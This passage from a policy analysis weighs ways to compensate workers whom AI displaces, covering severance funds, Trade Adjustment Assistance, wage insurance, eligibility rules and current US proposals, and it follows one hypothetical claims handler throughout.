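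Slow job-finding also changes the cost of extending benefits. Suppose a government offers 100 workers an extra month of benefits. If 30 would have been out of work that month anyway and the offer leads another ten to stay out, a quarter of the money goes to people who delayed returning to work. If 80 would have been out anyway and five more stay out, the extra month costs more than twice as much, but only about 6% of the money goes to people who delayed returning.

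Brazil resembles the second case. Gerard and colleagues report that half of dismissed workers still had no formal job after a year, long after benefits had ended. The cost of moral hazard, relative to the help given, was smaller than in comparable American estimates. They also point out that when nearly everyone is out of work for a long time, short-lived benefits are little better than severance at directing money to the people with the largest losses. If AI made re-employment slow for almost everyone, moral hazard would be less of a concern for a fund, but the fund would need to pay benefits for much longer than six months to direct more money to people with larger losses.

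### When the employer cannot pay

Workers can rely on unemployment benefits even if their employer fails, which is often not true of severance pay. Firms commonly dismiss their newest workers first, so a small round of layoffs costs little in severance. Parsons explains that deeper cuts reach workers with long service and large entitlements, so severance costs rise fastest when the firm is weakest. Once bankrupt, the firm may need a court's permission to pay severance. Private insurers do not cover severance costs, perhaps because they fear large layoffs at the firms they would insure.

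Because severance depends on the employer's ability to pay, workers who lose the same kind of job to AI could be compensated differently. An insurer that replaces a claims handler with AI to save money can probably afford severance. If she worked instead for a small contractor that went out of business when insurers switched to AI, she might get none. Paying severance in instalments would make the problem worse, because an employer that was solvent on a worker's last day could fail before the final payment.

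A separate fund can prevent this. In Norway, firms in the agreement pay into a joint fund each month based on their number of full-time employees, and the fund pays the worker, usually within two to eight weeks of her last day. Basten and colleagues found no sign that firms timed layoffs around the age of 50, as they might have if they had paid the severance themselves. But laying off workers doesn't raise a firm's contributions, so the firm has less reason to avoid layoffs. Parsons proposes adding severance to the American unemployment insurance system, in which employers already pay higher taxes if more of their former workers claim benefits.

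Individual savings accounts, like the Brazilian ones, also keep the money out of the employer's hands, and Gerard and colleagues count 13 countries that use them. But the worker bears the risk of losing her job early in her career, when her balance is still small. Where the employer pays severance directly, somebody has to enforce payment. Unpaid severance is the most common complaint in Brazil's labour disputes. Zimbabwe's rules once entitled a worker with 20 years' service to 433 weeks' pay, or more than eight years' wages, but Parsons doubts that employers routinely paid such sums.

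## Tying payments to retraining or a new job: trade adjustment and wage insurance

The Ethiopian experiment suggests that workers may not spend an unrestricted lump sum on retraining. For sixty years the United States ran Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which attached conditions to its payments to workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. TAA mainly paid them an income while they retrained, but older workers could choose wage insurance if they took a new job at lower pay. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, notes that members of Congress and AI companies have pointed to TAA as a model for future programmes.

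### What a worker received

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) describes how workers qualified for trade adjustment assistance. Three or more workers, their employer, their union or a state career centre had to petition the Department of Labor within a year of the layoff. An investigator then decided, usually within 60 days, whether the firm had cut jobs because of imports or because it had moved production abroad. Suppliers and customers of such firms could also qualify. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone the plant laid off within a three-year window could apply for benefits.

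Suppose the claims handler's employer had moved her work to an overseas office instead of an AI system. She could have chosen a course, with suggestions from career centre staff, and the government would have paid the fees, typically about $7,500 a year. Once enrolled, she could have drawn weekly payments after her ordinary unemployment benefits ended, for up to three years in all, provided she kept proving she was still on the course. The programme also covered 90% of the cost of looking for work elsewhere and moving there, though these allowances made up less than 0.1% of its spending. A tax credit helped with health insurance.

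TAA would therefore have paid for her nursing course directly and given her an income until she qualified. That income might have been too small, because the median was about $15,000 a year, or $1,250 a month, and she owes $1,800 a month on her mortgage. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that TAA spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each.

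### The programme's status in late 2026

The U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to accept petitions or certify new workers for TAA since 1 July 2022, when a termination clause took effect. Workers who had lost their jobs and held a certification by 30 June 2022 may still be eligible. Leibenluft reports that the Trump administration has proposed ending what remains of the program.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), which Representative Linda Sánchez introduced in March, would reopen the programme and repeal its termination clause. Independent Media Institute's *Why Congress Needs to Bring Back Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2026) supports the bill but predicts that it will struggle in Congress. In October, Senator Ron Wyden introduced the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which would create "transition wages" for people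 who retrain, regardless of why they lost their jobs. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many recent bills for workers displaced by AI centre on training. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

### Whether retraining paid off

The two most important evaluations of TAA reached very different conclusions. The US government commissioned the first, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), which followed people who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. It matched participants with similar manufacturing workers from the same areas who had claimed unemployment benefits but were not eligible for TAA. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, compared with six weeks for the others, and 51%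 gained a qualification, compared with 21%. Yet in the fourth year, participants earned about $3,300 less. Their total income was also lower, even with the extra benefits.

Hyman followed about 300,000 workers for up to ten years and found that TAA raised earnings. To estimate the effect, he used the fact that some investigators were more lenient than others. Suppose a strict investigator approves 60% of petitions and a lenient one approves 80%, and neither chooses which petitions to handle. The two groups of workers should then have similar prospects, apart from their access to TAA. If the lenient investigator's group earns $1,000 a year more on average, the gain must come from the extra 20% who won approval, so approval raised their earnings by about $5,000 a year each.

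| | Schochet and colleagues | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Similar workers who claimed unemployment benefits | Similar workers without TAA, using differences between investigators |
| During training | Much less work and lower earnings for two years | About $10,000 of earnings lost |
| Later | $3,300 less in the fourth year | About $50,000 more in total after ten years |
| At the end of the study | Gap had narrowed but not closed | Yearly gain had faded to nothing |

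Timing explains part of the disagreement. Many participants in the 2012 evaluation spent the first two years taking courses, which left only two years to benefit from the training. The later two years also fell during a deep recession, and most of the comparison workers had gone back to work before its worst point.

The choice of comparison group may matter more. People who can find a decent job quickly have little reason to start a long course, so participants may have had worse prospects from the start, in ways the data did not record. Schochet and colleagues tested this by comparing participants with people who had used up their unemployment benefits. Participants were more likely than this group to be working at the end of the four years, and earned about the same. The researchers regard this as the most favourable estimate, because it assumes that access to TAA did not affect whether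 people used up their benefits.

Hyman's study is the better guide to whether TAA helped the workers it covered, because it accounts for hidden differences between workers and covers a longer period. It is less useful for predicting how much a similar programme would help the claims handler, because its sample mostly represents stand-alone manufacturing plants and leaves out anyone who earned more than $50,000 a year. Hyman's method also measures the effect on borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject.

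Even the favourable estimate, a gain of $50,000 over ten years, is only about a fifth of the claims handler's expected loss. About a third of that gain came from higher wages and the rest from people working more. Hyman puts the return on TAA at between 0% and 9.1% a year, counting fees, extended benefits and lost earnings as costs.

The yearly gain faded only in states where training was short. Hyman suggests that short courses taught skills that employers soon stopped needing. A fund for workers displaced by AI would face the same risk, perhaps a greater one if AI keeps changing which skills employers want. Paying for a long course in a stable occupation would be safer than paying for a few months of software training.

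What people train for also affects whether they use their training. Schochet and colleagues found that only 37% of people who trained for a particular occupation were working in it. The share was above half for healthcare practitioners, who include nurses, but about a third for office and administrative support. The claims handler's plan to become a nurse therefore looks more promising than retraining for a different office job, although people who choose nursing may be unusually determined. Results also differed by age: younger participants had caught up with the comparison group by the middle of the third year, while older ones were still behind after four years.

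Training may be most useful where local jobs have disappeared. Hyman found that in areas with high unemployment, TAA made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Workers displaced by AI might not have such clear places to move to if the same occupation shrank everywhere at once.

### How wage insurance works

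TAA's wage insurance paid half of the gap between a worker's old and new pay. If w₀ is her old yearly pay and w her new pay, then

Yearly payment = ½ × (w₀ − w)

She had to be at least 50 when she started the new job, which could not pay more than $50,000 a year. Payments lasted up to two years and totaled at most $10,000. The two years began when she started work or when her ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first, so people who took longer to find a job could receive less.

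The claims handler, whose salary fell 20% from $70,000 to $56,000, would have received nothing, because at 45 she is too young and her new salary is above the earnings limit. If she had qualified, wage insurance would have replaced half of the $14,000 gap, or $7,000 a year, but the cap on benefits would have reduced her two-year total from $14,000 to $10,000. Many office workers displaced by AI would also earn too much to qualify unless lawmakers raised the earnings limit.

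An earnings limit can also make a lower-paid job worth more than a better-paid one. Suppose she were 50 and had one job offer at $50,000 and another at $51,000. Over two years, she would receive $110,000 from the first job, including $10,000 of wage insurance, but only $102,000 from the second. Hyman and colleagues found no bunching of new salaries just below the limit, so few workers seem to have adjusted their pay to qualify. Reducing payments gradually as earnings rise would avoid the problem.

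Below the limits, wage insurance raises the income from every job that pays less than the old one. Her total income would be w + ½(w₀ − w), or half her old salary plus half her new one. A job at $46,000 would give her $58,000 a year, and one at $56,000 would give her $63,000. Taking the lower-paid job would therefore cost her only $5,000 a year while the payments lasted. Economists expect this to make workers less choosy and to make them search harder, since any job they find is worth more to them. Both effects should shorten their time out of work. However, a worker risks taking a poor job for the sake of the payments and still being in it when they stop.

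### Workers just above and below 50

Hyman and colleagues tested these predictions by comparing people laid off shortly before and shortly after turning 50. Both groups could use TAA's training and extended benefits, but only the older group could immediately claim wage insurance. The main difficulty is that American disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. They therefore checked whether outcomes also jumped at 50 among workers whose firms had applied for TAA and been turned down.

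Two years after the layoff, being just over 50 raised employment by 8.8 percentage points in the approved group and lowered it by 7.7 points in the rejected group. The difference, about 16 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance. Nearly half of it comes from the fall in the rejected group, who were not in TAA, so the estimate assumes that the loosening of disability rules at 50 affected both groups equally. Results at age 55 support this assumption. Disability rules loosen again then while wage insurance stays the same, and employment in the approved group fell by about as much as it had in the rejected group at 50.

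Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect had disappeared after four. Eligible workers spent about three months less out of work after the layoff and earned $18,260 (27%) more over four years, not counting the insurance payments. Wage insurance mostly helped people find work sooner, without making them more likely to find it eventually. About 80% of workers just under 50, who were not eligible, found a job within four years.

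Eligible workers did not start on lower pay, although the theory predicts they would accept less. Hyman and colleagues' explanation is that long unemployment lowers the wages people can get. People who return to work sooner avoid some of that loss, which can offset their willingness to accept lower pay.

The scheme also seems to have saved the government money. Payments and administration cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, while the government gained about $10,800 from extra income tax and lower spending on unemployment benefits. More than half of the saving came from unemployment benefits, which lasted much longer under TAA than they usually do. A government whose benefits stop after 26 weeks would save nothing on them by helping someone back to work in the ninth month, but it would still collect more tax. The estimate also excludes possible savings on disability benefits and other programmes.

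This doesn't show that wage insurance works better than retraining. Some of the workers just under 50 were presumably on TAA courses during the first two years, which would have reduced their employment. The researchers' simulations leave out training and still produce about half of the estimated reduction in time out of work, so courses are unlikely to explain all of it. But the gains Hyman found from training built up over ten years, and the wage insurance study covers only four. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used data from Virginia and found that the two may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

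Wage insurance might also work less well on a large scale. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, so employers had no reason to change the wages they offered. If millions of displaced workers had wage insurance, employers could offer less because the government would make up part of the difference. Some recipients who found work sooner would also be taking jobs that other unemployed people would have got.

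### A Canadian trial with a tighter deadline

Canada tested wage insurance in a randomised trial in the mid-1990s, with much weaker results. Researchers enrolled 8,144 displaced workers with at least three years' continuous employment and offered half of them a supplement (Voyer 2010, *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*). The supplement covered 75% of the gap between old and new pay, a higher share than under the American scheme, up to 250 Canadian dollars a week. Workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks of the offer. Payments stopped two years after the offer, so a person who searched for six months could receive at most eighteen months of payments.

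The supplement raised the share of workers who found a full-time job within six months by 4.4 percentage points. But fifteen months after enrolment, average earnings were 4.6% lower in the supplement group, which suggests that some people took worse jobs than they otherwise would have. The offer had almost no effect on the time people spent on unemployment benefits. The supplement cost the government 1,340 Canadian dollars per person offered it, before tax on the payments.

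Only two in ten workers received any money, because six in ten had not found a job by the deadline, and others either had found one that paid as well as their old job or did not claim the supplement. Recipients got an average of 8,705 Canadian dollars, which Voyer calls an important source of temporary income.

Canada's 26-week deadline probably explains part of the difference from the United States. More than 40% of the eligible American workers who found new jobs took longer than that, so they would not have qualified in Canada. The United States had used the same deadline in a pilot before 2009, and few workers received payments. A German scheme without that deadline also had few participants, perhaps because people had to apply before starting the new job.

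Random assignment makes the Canadian estimate more trustworthy for the scheme it tested. The American study depends on more assumptions. Its main results come from firms where the researchers expected many workers to claim, although including all firms did not change the broad conclusions. Designers should therefore not count on wage insurance to pay for itself. Voyer argues this matters less if the aim is compensation. A payment that does little to speed up job search can still replace part of someone's lost wages.

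#### One payment for starting work

A bonus for starting a job by a deadline is the lump-sum version of this idea. Several American experiments offered one to unemployed workers, and employment rose by much less than it did under wage insurance. But the bonuses were about a tenth as large as the average wage insurance payment, so the comparison does not show that regular payments work better. The two also compensate people differently, because someone who had recovered her old salary would get the same $5,600 bonus as someone who had lost half of it, but would get nothing from wage insurance.

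### Contingent and fixed income streams compared

Wage insurance suits moderate pay cuts. Under the American program, a worker who moved from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one would have received $5,000 a year for two years, half of what she lost. A worker who fell from $70,000 to $35,000 would have reached the $10,000 limit in seven months and recovered only 14% of her two-year loss.

A compensation fund could drop these limits and pay half the gap until the worker turned 65. The table applies this to the claims handler and compares it with a fixed income of $15,700 a year for twenty years. All amounts are present values at a real discount rate of 2%.

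| What happens | Her loss | Half the pay gap until 65 | Fixed income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay stays $14,000 lower | $256,000 | $111,000 | $256,000 |
| Equal pay after two years | $55,000 | $10,000 | $256,000 |
| Never works again | $1,145,000 | Nothing | $256,000 |

Wage insurance avoids overpaying her if her earnings recover, but it pays her nothing if she never works again or during the first six months, when she has no wages to top up. A fund that relied on it would need another payment for people without work. In Canada, most of the workers would have needed that payment for at least the first six months.

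The three kinds of income stream also differ in how much she gains by taking a job at $56,000 a year. If she loses an unemployment benefit of half her old pay, she gains $404 a week. Wage insurance of $7,000 a year would raise that to about $540. With a fixed income and no unemployment benefit, she would gain her full wage of $1,077 a week.

Wage insurance and a fixed income are easier to rank once she is in work. Under wage insurance, she keeps only half of any pay rise until she is back at her old salary, while a fixed income lets her keep all of it. This may not matter much over two years, since she will get the full benefit of a better job after the payments end, but over twenty years it would be a strong reason not to seek promotion or longer hours. The American and Canadian schemes both paid for two years at most, so they provide no evidence on how people would respond to payments lasting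 that long.

TAA's weekly payments stopped when a worker left training, which gave her a reason to stay on a course rather than take a job. Hyman found no evidence that the subsidies led people to put off looking for work. Even so, a training requirement can push people to take courses they don't need just to keep their income, and retraining does little for a 62-year-old who would retire soon after finishing.

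Fixed payments need the least paperwork because the fund only has to establish once that the worker lost her job and how much to pay her. Wage insurance requires proof of her old salary and repeated checks on her new one, and TAA also checked that people were still enrolled in training. These checks need not cost much. Hyman and colleagues put the administrative cost of wage insurance at about $149 per eligible worker, although that figure leaves out the time workers spent on forms. The bigger problem may be that eligible workers never receive the money because they miss a deadline or do not know the scheme exists.

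### Earnings records cannot show wellbeing

Most of this evidence comes from payroll and benefit records, which contain nothing about life satisfaction, mental health, savings or debt. Schochet and colleagues also interviewed people about health, household income, housing and family life, but life satisfaction was not among the main outcomes. They found no effect on family structure. Participants were less likely to have health insurance in the period after losing their jobs, despite the tax credit, because fewer of them had an employer to provide it.

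The Canadian researchers held group discussions about halfway through the 26 weeks. Workers said losing their jobs had devastated them, and they saw returning to work as important to their identity and self-esteem as well as their finances. They liked the supplement as a cushion and said it made them consider a wider range of jobs. Voyer believes it removed much of the anxiety for those who could benefit, but the researchers did not compare anxiety between the two halves of the trial.

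Spending three fewer months out of work could plausibly improve wellbeing, since life satisfaction fell sharply among Germans who became unemployed. A lower-paid job in an unfamiliar field might undo some of that benefit. None of these studies tested whether people who took such a job with wage insurance were more satisfied years later than those who had kept looking for a better one or gone back to college.

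## Deciding who qualifies and what triggers payment

Before Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) paid a worker, an investigator had to agree that she had lost her job because of foreign trade. A scheme for workers displaced by AI would need its own rule for who qualifies, and the best rule depends on how the scheme pays. If a fund pays a lump sum, it decides once about each worker and will struggle to recover the money if it was wrong. It can stop monthly payments, but only if it keeps checking whether the worker qualifies.

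### What mistakes cost under each form of payment

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fund, and 600 of them lost their jobs to AI. The fund gets one decision in ten wrong, so it refuses 60 people who should qualify and approves 40 who should not. It pays each approved worker either $48,000 at once or $1,000 a month for four years. If it pays monthly, it reviews all 580 recipients after a year, at a cost of $500 each. The review catches 30 of the 40 mistaken approvals but also cuts off 11 workers who should have kept their payments. The table ignores interest.

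| | Lump sum | Monthly payments with one review |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to people who should not qualify | $1,920,000 | $840,000 |
| Cost of reviews | None | $290,000 |
| Withheld from the 60 people wrongly refused | $2,880,000 | $2,880,000 |
| Withheld from the 11 people wrongly cut off | None | $396,000 |

Paying monthly saves $1,080,000 on mistaken approvals, but the cost of the review and its errors offsets nearly two thirds of that. A second review a year later would not be worth holding, because it would cost about $270,000 and the ten workers still wrongly approved would have only $240,000 left to collect.

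The fund can correct a wrong refusal equally well under either form, by paying the lump sum late or by paying the missed months. But a fund that cannot recover mistaken payments has a reason to be stricter at the start. Suppose it tightened its test, so that it wrongly approved only 20 people but wrongly refused 120. Its accounts would show the $960,000 it saved, but not the additional $2,880,000 it withheld from workers who had lost their jobs to AI.

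### How TAA's test of cause worked in practice

A strict test can shut out every applicant, as the one for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) did in its early years. The original 1962 law required workers to show that increased imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Leibenluft reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years. He blames the wording of the law, the responsible commission's even stricter reading of it, and apparent neglect by the White House. The first approvals came in November 1969.

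Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974, and the government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982, so a worker's chances depended heavily on the year she applied. Applications also dropped, which one expert attributed to a widespread belief that the programme had closed.

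Even in calmer years, TAA failed to reach most of the workers it was meant to help. Between 2004 and 2006 it covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Leibenluft compares this with an estimate that competition from China cost as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. The comparison is rough because it sets a yearly count against a total, but at that rate TAA would have needed about 15 years to cover 2 million people. Service workers, such as the claims handler, could not qualify until 2009.

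Workers who did qualify often waited months or years after the layoff for help, partly because of the certification process. Leibenluft thinks TAA's designers and administrators worked harder to keep the wrong workers out than to get the right ones in. Refusals had political consequences too. He cites a study of the 2004 election in which job losses to foreign competition reduced the vote for the president's party more than other job losses did, especially where more workers had been refused TAA.

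Removing the test of cause would still leave some workers unpaid, because many people do not claim benefits they are entitled to. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites research finding that confusing rules and a complicated application deter eligible workers from claiming unemployment insurance. A lump sum may help because it requires only one application. But a worker who misses the deadline for a lump sum loses the whole payment, while one who claims a monthly benefit late may lose only a few months of it.

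### Why AI would be harder to identify than imports

TAA's investigators could count imports or see that a plant had moved to Mexico, but with AI, the cause of a layoff could be unclear even to the employer. The claims handler's company might buy an AI system and lay her off six months later, when business is down. It might instead give her work to a contractor that uses AI, or lose its customers to a cheaper rival that uses it. A test that counted only her employer's own use of AI would exclude her in the last two cases. A broader test would require the fund to investigate firms that had never employed her.

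Employers' explanations are a poor guide to whether AI caused a layoff. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* describes "AI washing", in which a company cuts jobs for other reasons and credits AI to please its shareholders. Epic Games, by contrast, explicitly denied that AI was behind its layoffs of more than 1,000 people. Compensation would give employers new reasons to misstate the cause. If a public fund paid, an employer could help its former staff by blaming AI, at no expense to itself, whereas an employer that had to pay the compensation would blame the economy.

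Layoffs caused by AI could often be plausibly blamed on the economy. According to AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, research suggests that up to 90% of job losses related to automation happen in the first year of recessions. The fund would therefore receive most of its claims when it was hardest to tell whether AI or the recession had caused a layoff, and when, on Davis and von Wachter's evidence, each worker's loss was largest.

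People inside the company may be better placed to judge. In the 1960s some American unions and employers negotiated automation funds, which labour, management and outside experts ran jointly. Leibenluft describes one at the meatpacker Armour, where the people running the fund learned from early failures and improved its mix of retraining and help with moving. But this approach depends on a union, and only about one in ten American workers now belongs to one.

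### Three rules that do not require proof of cause

A scheme can avoid the question of cause by covering every displaced worker, covering listed occupations, or switching on payments when unemployment is high.

#### Every displaced worker

President Nixon proposed the first option in 1973, with a plan to phase out TAA and offer better unemployment benefits to everyone. Leibenluft favours a similar approach today, with extra help for workers whom AI harms in particular ways. He points out that an AI-only scheme could treat a well-paid professional much more generously than a low-paid worker who lost her job for some other reason. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also prioritises stronger unemployment insurance, and warns that a separate AI programme would face problems with its eligibility criteria and with getting Congress to renew it.

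Covering every displaced worker, whatever the cause, would be expensive. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million long-serving Americans lost their jobs, or about 1.1 million a year. Paying each of them $48,000 would cost about $53 billion a year. If AI had caused one in ten of those losses, a scheme that could identify them perfectly would cost $5.3 billion a year. A government that covers everyone will therefore probably want smaller payments, or payments that stop when people recover, as unemployment insurance and wage insurance do. Large lump sums are easier to afford under a narrow rule, but narrow rules are the hardest to apply. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favors targeted policies over sweeping ones, on the grounds that AI's effects will be uneven.

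#### Listed occupations

Leibenluft suggests that workers in high-risk occupations or industries could qualify automatically when they lose their jobs. The fund would need to check only a job title and a dismissal, so it could pay within days. Automatic qualification suits a lump sum because the fund would have little left to review afterwards.

The mistakes would affect people near the edge of the list. A claims handler whose employer closed after a fraud would be paid as if AI had replaced her, while someone whom AI had replaced in an unlisted job would get nothing until officials updated the list. Choosing the occupations is also harder than ranking them by exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that changes in employment were concentrated in occupations where AI automates the work rather than helping people do it. A list based on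 exposure alone would include both kinds of occupation. Once a job title was worth $48,000, unions, employers and professional bodies would also lobby over which titles to include.

#### A threshold for the whole economy

Under the third option, benefits last longer or get larger for everyone out of work when unemployment passes a set level, so no one has to make judgements about individual workers.

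AI could do a great deal of harm without raising unemployment to the threshold for payments. Suppose the labour force is 170 million, unemployment starts at 4.5%, and payments begin at 8.5%. If all 6.1 million workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt lost their jobs and kept looking for work, unemployment would reach only about 8.1%. People who gave up looking would not count as unemployed. A threshold for each state or occupation would trigger payments sooner but require more complicated rules.

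A threshold also works better with an income stream than with a lump sum. A worker laid off in May would not get a lump sum if those payments began in June, but she could receive longer benefits that began in June if she was still out of work.

Some proposals apply a threshold to much larger shocks. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, suggests assets that pay out if machines take most jobs. He estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk of loss would cost about $300 a year. But that premium covers only one year's wages, and covering twenty years, discounted at 2% a year, would raise it to about $4,900. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, would use an index of job disruption to trigger a tax on corporate equity. He argues that mass job loss would shrink the income and payroll taxes that governments rely on, while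 the companies that had replaced their workers might be rising sharply in value.

### Jobs that employers never filled

Every rule so far, except the broadest thresholds, applies only after someone loses a job, so these rules may miss much of AI's effect. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

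A payment triggered by dismissal would miss people whom a company would have hired if it had not adopted AI. Suppose an insurer has 20 claims handlers and four leave each year. If it brings in AI and stops replacing them, it will have eight left after three years without having dismissed anyone. The twelve people it would otherwise have hired get no severance and have no layoff to report. They also cannot prove they would have been hired, because dozens of applicants could make the same claim.

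The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed to the gap. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued, but white-collar hiring might have slowed anyway. RAISE US has ties to the companies involved. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

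Payroll records somewhat strengthen the case that AI is reducing junior employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment held steady. They controlled for shocks to each firm, so a company's borrowing costs alone should not explain why it cut back on some junior jobs and not others. The result also holds without technology firms, where the pandemic boom was especially large. But companies may still have hired too many juniors in the exposed occupations.

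New graduates are also losing pay. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that initial employment fell five percentage points among those with the most AI-exposed degrees, and that their earnings fell 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. The drop in earnings is about as large as the one Farber's displaced workers had in the 1980s, though the two studies measured it differently. Yet most recent graduates have not worked long enough to claim unemployment insurance, as The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* explains.

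There is a principled reason to treat graduates differently from the dismissed claims handler. Leibenluft argues that losing a job, an income and a place in the community harms people in a way that never having had them does not. Graduates are also less likely to have a mortgage to pay. But a government that compensated only dismissed workers would ask nothing of employers who cut jobs through attrition, and would leave young people to bear much of the cost.

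A lump sum for each of the people who would have been hired is impractical because nobody can identify them. A government could instead offer an allowance to any young person looking for work, or create jobs. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser whom Irwin and Brown quote, wants to spend the revenue from AI-driven productivity on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that full employment should take priority over cash compensation.

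The shortfall also affects displaced workers. A claims handler dismissed by another company would have applied for the twelve jobs that the insurer never advertised. If hiring stays weak, her search will take longer, and six months of benefits will cover less of it.

### What current proposals would pay

Senator Wyden's bill would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to Blake (2026) in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. A separate jobseeker's allowance would cover people outside the unemployment insurance system, such as gig workers. Blake describes the bill's transition wages as help for people displaced by technology, but eligibility would not depend on why a worker lost her job, which avoids TAA's problem of proving cause. Reports differ on whether retraining support would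 last up to 26 extra weeks or up to two years.

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax the AI industry to pay for an AI Horizon Fund. Its backers, in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), describe a mix of training, stronger unemployment benefits and paid national service. Sperling, one of the backers, suggests that the service jobs could help entry-level workers whom AI is squeezing out, so the bill might reach some people who were never hired.

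In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting workers choose between their state's unemployment insurance fund and one run by a union or similar organisation. The ones run by these organisations would pay workers' benefits and help them retrain or find work. He expects them to respond better to workers' needs and to help unions grow.

The AI Dividend already pays people. Gizmodo reports that its organisers hoped to distribute $3 million by the end of 2026, enough to give 250 people $1,000 a month for a year. The programme counts lost opportunities as well as lost jobs, so it could help a freelancer whose clients have stopped hiring them. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that many freelancers don't pay into existing social insurance and can't expect anything from it.

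| | Trigger | Recipients | Form | Duration | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's bill | Job loss or job search, with longer benefits at 8.5% unemployment | Unemployed people, including gig workers | Regular benefits and transition wages | Up to 52 weeks when unemployment is high, with more for retraining | Separate bill to tax data centres |
| Kelly's bill | Job loss for benefits, wider access to training and service jobs | Displaced and entry-level workers | Regular benefits, training and paid work | Benefits while looking for work | Tax on the AI industry |
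| Solidarity Insurance | Job loss | Workers who choose a union-run fund | Regular benefits and retraining | During unemployment | Payroll contributions and federal subsidies |
| AI Dividend | Lost pay, work or opportunities because of AI | 25 to 50 people | $1,000 a month | One year | $300,000 to start with |

Robert Litan, an economist at Brookings, has long supported wage insurance, which Brookings (2016) promoted as a potentially bipartisan idea. His later *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* estimates the cost of a newer plan for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Marinescu would also add wage insurance and retraining to longer unemployment benefits for workers displaced by AI.

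Germany's Kurzarbeit, or short-time work, is triggered before workers are dismissed. When business is slack, an employer can cut its workers' hours, and the government replaces part of their lost pay. AI Frontiers credits it with helping Germany avoid a rise in unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis. It works best when the lost hours are likely to come back. If AI has taken over the claims handler's work for good, short-time pay would not save her job, but it would give her time to look for another before she loses it.

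All four plans in the table rely mainly on regular payments rather than a lump sum. This seems to be because most of them extend unemployment insurance, and their supporters argue mainly about who should qualify, how long benefits should last and who should pay. Hertel-Fernandez, for example, cites the experience of countries where unions help to run the safety net and a poll in which at least half of voters supported his idea. Neither is evidence about whether workers would do better with a lump sum. Leibenluft has good evidence for wage insurance for older workers, but it comes from a comparison with people who were not eligible for it, not with people who received a lump sum. Kelly's bill would also help people start businesses, and the results from Kenya and Taiwan suggest that money upfront could matter for that purpose.

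The time it takes to decide claims is a better reason to start with regular payments. A fund can pay $1,000 a month from the first week, while it is still deciding whether a worker qualifies, but advancing her $48,000 would be much riskier. In the example of 1,000 applicants, provisional payments to the 400 who should not qualify would cost $800,000 if every decision took two months, and $2.4 million if every decision took six. After deciding the claims, the fund would still have to choose whether to pay successful applicants the rest monthly or at once.

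## Letting workers choose the form of payment

Once a fund has approved a claim, it could let the worker decide how to take the money. Workers know things about themselves that the fund would struggle to find out. Suppose one worker owes $10,000 on credit cards at 25% interest, while a colleague with the same job, salary and length of service has no debts but has a gambling problem. The first would gain from having cash at once and the second would be safer with monthly payments, but their employer's records wouldn't show the difference.

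Workers' preferences seem to reflect this kind of knowledge. In the Ethiopian factory experiment, the women who most wanted monthly payments also spent a lump sum fastest.

A worker may choose badly in the weeks after losing her job, when she is worried about next month's bills. Choice can also cost the fund more if people who expect to live longest or stay out of work longest pick the stream.

### American service members in the 1990s

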